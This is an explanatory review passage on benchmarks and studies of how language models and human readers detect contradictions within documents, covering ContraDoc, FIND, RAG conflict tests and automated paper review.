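*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* still used ContraDoc in October 2026, with an instruction to determine whether each document is self-contradictory. A model may correctly answer "yes" but rely on the wrong sentences, so Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on the evidence for the inconsistency in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*.

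With a plain prompt, GPT-4o detected 76% of the inconsistent documents in ContraDoc, a far higher share than GPT-4 did in 2023, but it also wrongly flagged 40% of the consistent ones. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the inconsistent documents. When the researchers had it review its own answer, false alarms fell to 14% and detection to 67%.

They also joined inconsistent documents in pairs, so each new document had two planted sentences. They ran GPT-4o several times on each one, took a majority vote on whether it was inconsistent, and pooled the evidence the model quoted. The model called 88% of these documents inconsistent but found both planted sentences in fewer than 5% of them. It found exactly one in about 69%, a figure calculated from the published averages.

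The model seems to stop searching after it finds one conflict. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it specified "mutually contradictory sentences" as evidence, which doesn't describe two unrelated conflicts well.

Tan and colleagues try to fix this by deleting the sentences that the model quotes and asking again, until it reports no more contradictions. A final call then removes weak evidence from the combined list. On the original documents, this method raised the share in which GPT-4o found the planted sentence from 54% to only 57%. Without the final call, the share was 63%, but GPT-4o quoted an average of six sentences per document instead of two.

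### Financial reports and books

The documents in ContraDoc are only a few pages long. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic test called FIND, whose 375 test documents have a median length of about 35,000 tokens, or 60 pages. Financial experts inserted an inconsistency into each document by hand. Creating and checking each inconsistency took an average of two hours.

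Some of the errors are numerical, such as a table that gives a school district's enrollment as 5,155 when its rows add up to 5,208. Others are structural, such as a sentence about part-time work that refers readers to a table about occupations. The rest are conceptual. In one, a company's short-term liabilities include revenue that it won't recognize for more than a year, an error that readers can spot only if they know the accounting rule.

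Most of the documents date from 2025, so a model is unlikely to detect the change by having memorized the original. The model has to list every inconsistency it can find, and its score is the share of documents for which the list includes the inserted one. GPT-5 scored 64%. The newer scores in the table come from *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an article from Kensho, the researchers' employer.

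| Source | Average length in tokens | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labor statistics reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Credit analyses of planned bond deals | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% |
| Nonfiction books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 61% | 63% |
| Cities' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 49% | 60% |
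| Average | 63,000 | 61% | 64% | 67% | 76% |

GPT-5.5 missed 24% of inconsistencies, compared with 36% for GPT-5. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, also did better than GPT-5. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

Scores on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Lovering and colleagues also collected 25 computer science papers in which the authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version. GPT-5 found the inconsistency in 12 of them. In 45 financial reports with errors that analysts had discovered, the best models found only about 7% to 11%. Those errors are mostly wrong totals in long tables, and showing that one exists takes 19 pieces of text on average, compared with five for the inserted errors. Both collections contain only errors that a person eventually noticed, so they don't show how models do on errors that people overlook.

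### Errors that nobody had labeled

Many of GPT-5's other suggestions were correct too. On 50 computer science papers, it made 196 suggestions besides the known errors it found, and two of the researchers judged 136 of them (69%) to be real inconsistencies. On the documents in the main test, financial experts judged just over half of its suggestions to be real. According to Kensho, this is about one previously undiscovered inconsistency per financial document and three per research paper.

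None of the inconsistencies found in the research papers changed a paper's conclusions. In one paper, a table listed an F1 score higher than both the precision and the recall it averages, which is impossible. In another, the table left out a test whose results were promised in the text.

Such errors cause trouble for tests that treat unedited documents as consistent. Suppose a share u of these documents contain an unnoticed error. If a system flags a share d of those and a share a of the truly consistent ones, its measured false-alarm rate is

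(1 − u)a + ud

With u = 30%, d = 80% and a = 10%, the measured rate is 31%, about three times the true rate of 10%. If the system improves and catches 95% of the hidden errors, its measured rate rises to 35.5%, which makes it look worse. For research papers with three undiscovered errors each, u could be close to 100%, and the measured rate would be almost useless for estimating false alarms.

The same problem could affect any test that treats unedited text as free of errors, including ContraDoc and the fairy tales with planted plot holes. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 40% on ContraDoc may therefore be somewhat too high, though ContraDoc's texts are short and few are likely to contain several errors. FIND avoids the problem by scoring only the inserted error and having people grade a sample of the other suggestions.

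That grading is itself difficult. The financial experts initially agreed on only 59% of GPT-5's suggestions, and the two researchers who graded the papers agreed on 68%. Both groups settled the rest by discussion.

A draft of the FIND paper itself shows why people disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that the draft's table implied about 208 suggestions on the 50 papers, while its abstract gave 196. The abstract's count excluded the 12 known errors that GPT-5 had recovered. The conflict was therefore defeasible, but the abstract didn't mention the exclusion that resolved it. The two models also found five real errors in the draft that the researchers had missed.

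### Length, distance and the number of documents

FIND suggests that models do worse on longer documents. After adjusting for the source and type of error, Lovering and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 2.6 percentage points lower for every 10,000 extra tokens. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 did better on quarterly reports than on credit analyses a fifth as long. Length had no clear effect in ContraDoc, but even its longest documents are short compared with FIND's.

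The evidence on how position affects detection is weaker. Kensho reports that the models struggle with evidence that appears late in a document and with structural errors. But the experts placed most of FIND's inconsistencies in the first half of the document, so the test contains few late ones.

In ContraDoc, GPT-4 detected contradictions more often when the conflicting statements were farther apart. It found 89% of planted sentences that were more than four sentences away from the text they contradicted, 63% of those that were closer, and 51% when the conflict was within a single sentence. Li and colleagues suspect that the types of contradiction differ between these groups, which would mean that distance itself isn't the cause.

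In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) compared conflicts within one document with conflicts between two. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model to answer from. They gave models sets of documents, some containing a planted contradiction, and asked whether the documents contained conflicting information.

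Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing separate documents than at checking a single document for consistency. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of the conflicts between two documents but only 33% of those within one. Claude 3 Sonnet, when instructed to think step by step, detected 83% and 45%, respectively.

The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the missed conflicts. A model asked whether "the documents" contain conflicting information may take this to mean conflicts between documents. Some of the missed conflicts were also not subtle. In one planted example, one sentence says that a basketball player reached a list of the all-time top five scorers on a given date, and the next says that he did not reach it on that date. Asking whether any document contradicts itself or another document would show how much the wording matters.

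A third type of conflict involved three documents. In the researchers' example, one says that a family always goes somewhere tropical in winter, another that they ski every winter, and a third that they take only one vacation a year. The results for this type are hard to trust because two annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 examples. In one printed example, two of the three documents are identical.

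Gokul and colleagues also found that most models detected a conflict more easily if it concerned an important statement. Placing two conflicting documents far apart in the set did not lower accuracy, and with the basic prompt it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 19 points. That difference almost disappeared with step-by-step instructions.

### Contradictions in papers under review

Reviewers of scientific papers are supposed to notice contradictions as well as assess other things. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Imitation* whether automated review systems notice contradictions while writing an ordinary review.

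They used 257 papers from AI conferences. For each paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro built a network linking the main claims to the evidence, methods and details behind them. The researchers then created several versions of the paper, each with one passage rewritten to cause a contradiction. This produced 1,164 contradictions, in passages ranging from main claims (distance 0) to details several links away. OpenAI's o3 judged whether a review had identified the contradiction.

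The researchers' system, based on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times before writing its review. With four reviews per paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. Part of that lead comes from the model, since another system also improved considerably when the researchers ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.

All the systems generally caught fewer contradictions as the distance from the main claims grew. Teo and colleagues regard this distance as a measure of how serious an error is. But authors tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so changing one probably creates conflicts with more of the paper and gives a reviewer more chances to notice the contradiction.

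On papers withdrawn by their authors because of real errors, their system mentioned the stated error in only 16% of cases, or 26% counting similar criticisms. This result is hard to compare with the one for inserted contradictions because many of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics or physics, where a false step in a proof need not contradict anything else in the paper. Still, inserted contradictions may be easier to detect than real ones, because a rewritten passage can fit poorly with the surrounding text. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 inserted contradictions did not flow naturally.

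*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, on a similar task. On 24 papers with inserted errors, the model found 60% of the errors with a plain prompt and 72% as part of a review system. In the review system, it found 85% of errors in experiments and 83% of errors in claims, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index. A reader can catch such a change within a single equation, so the length of the text can't explain why the model missed so many.

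### Readers who miss contradictions

People are also unreliable at this task. Li and colleagues gave people 150 ContraDoc documents, half of them inconsistent. The participants detected 36% of the inconsistent documents and quoted the right evidence for 27%, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. On the same documents, GPT-4 detected about 40% and quoted the right evidence for 35%, with fewer false alarms. The annotators who had checked the planted contradictions had an easier task because they saw the two conflicting passages highlighted.

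Psychologists found similar failures much earlier. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) had people read short paragraphs containing contradictory statements. Many did not notice. When these readers later had to recall the text, they often remembered only one of the statements or neither, or they explained the conflict away. Otero and Kintsch think such readers rely too much on their overall interpretation of the text or on what they already believed.

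In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told readers to look for contradictions and put the conflicting sentences next to each other. Some readers still missed the contradictions and rated their own understanding as high. This happened more often when the two sentences were at the end of a three-paragraph text.

Researchers studying children have tried to separate two causes similar to those proposed for models. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* contrasts failing to hold both statements in memory with remembering both but failing to compare them. *Validation of illustrated texts* describes a theory of reading that would explain failures of comparison. In this theory, readers check new information by simple pattern matching, so they may accept a statement because it resembles what came before, even if the details don't fit.

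*Text validation* reports experiments that come close to separating these causes in adults. Readers who judged whether sentences were consistent with a text overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions in the next experiment, people were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. This suggests that the readers who overlooked the conflicts had the necessary information in memory but did not use it.
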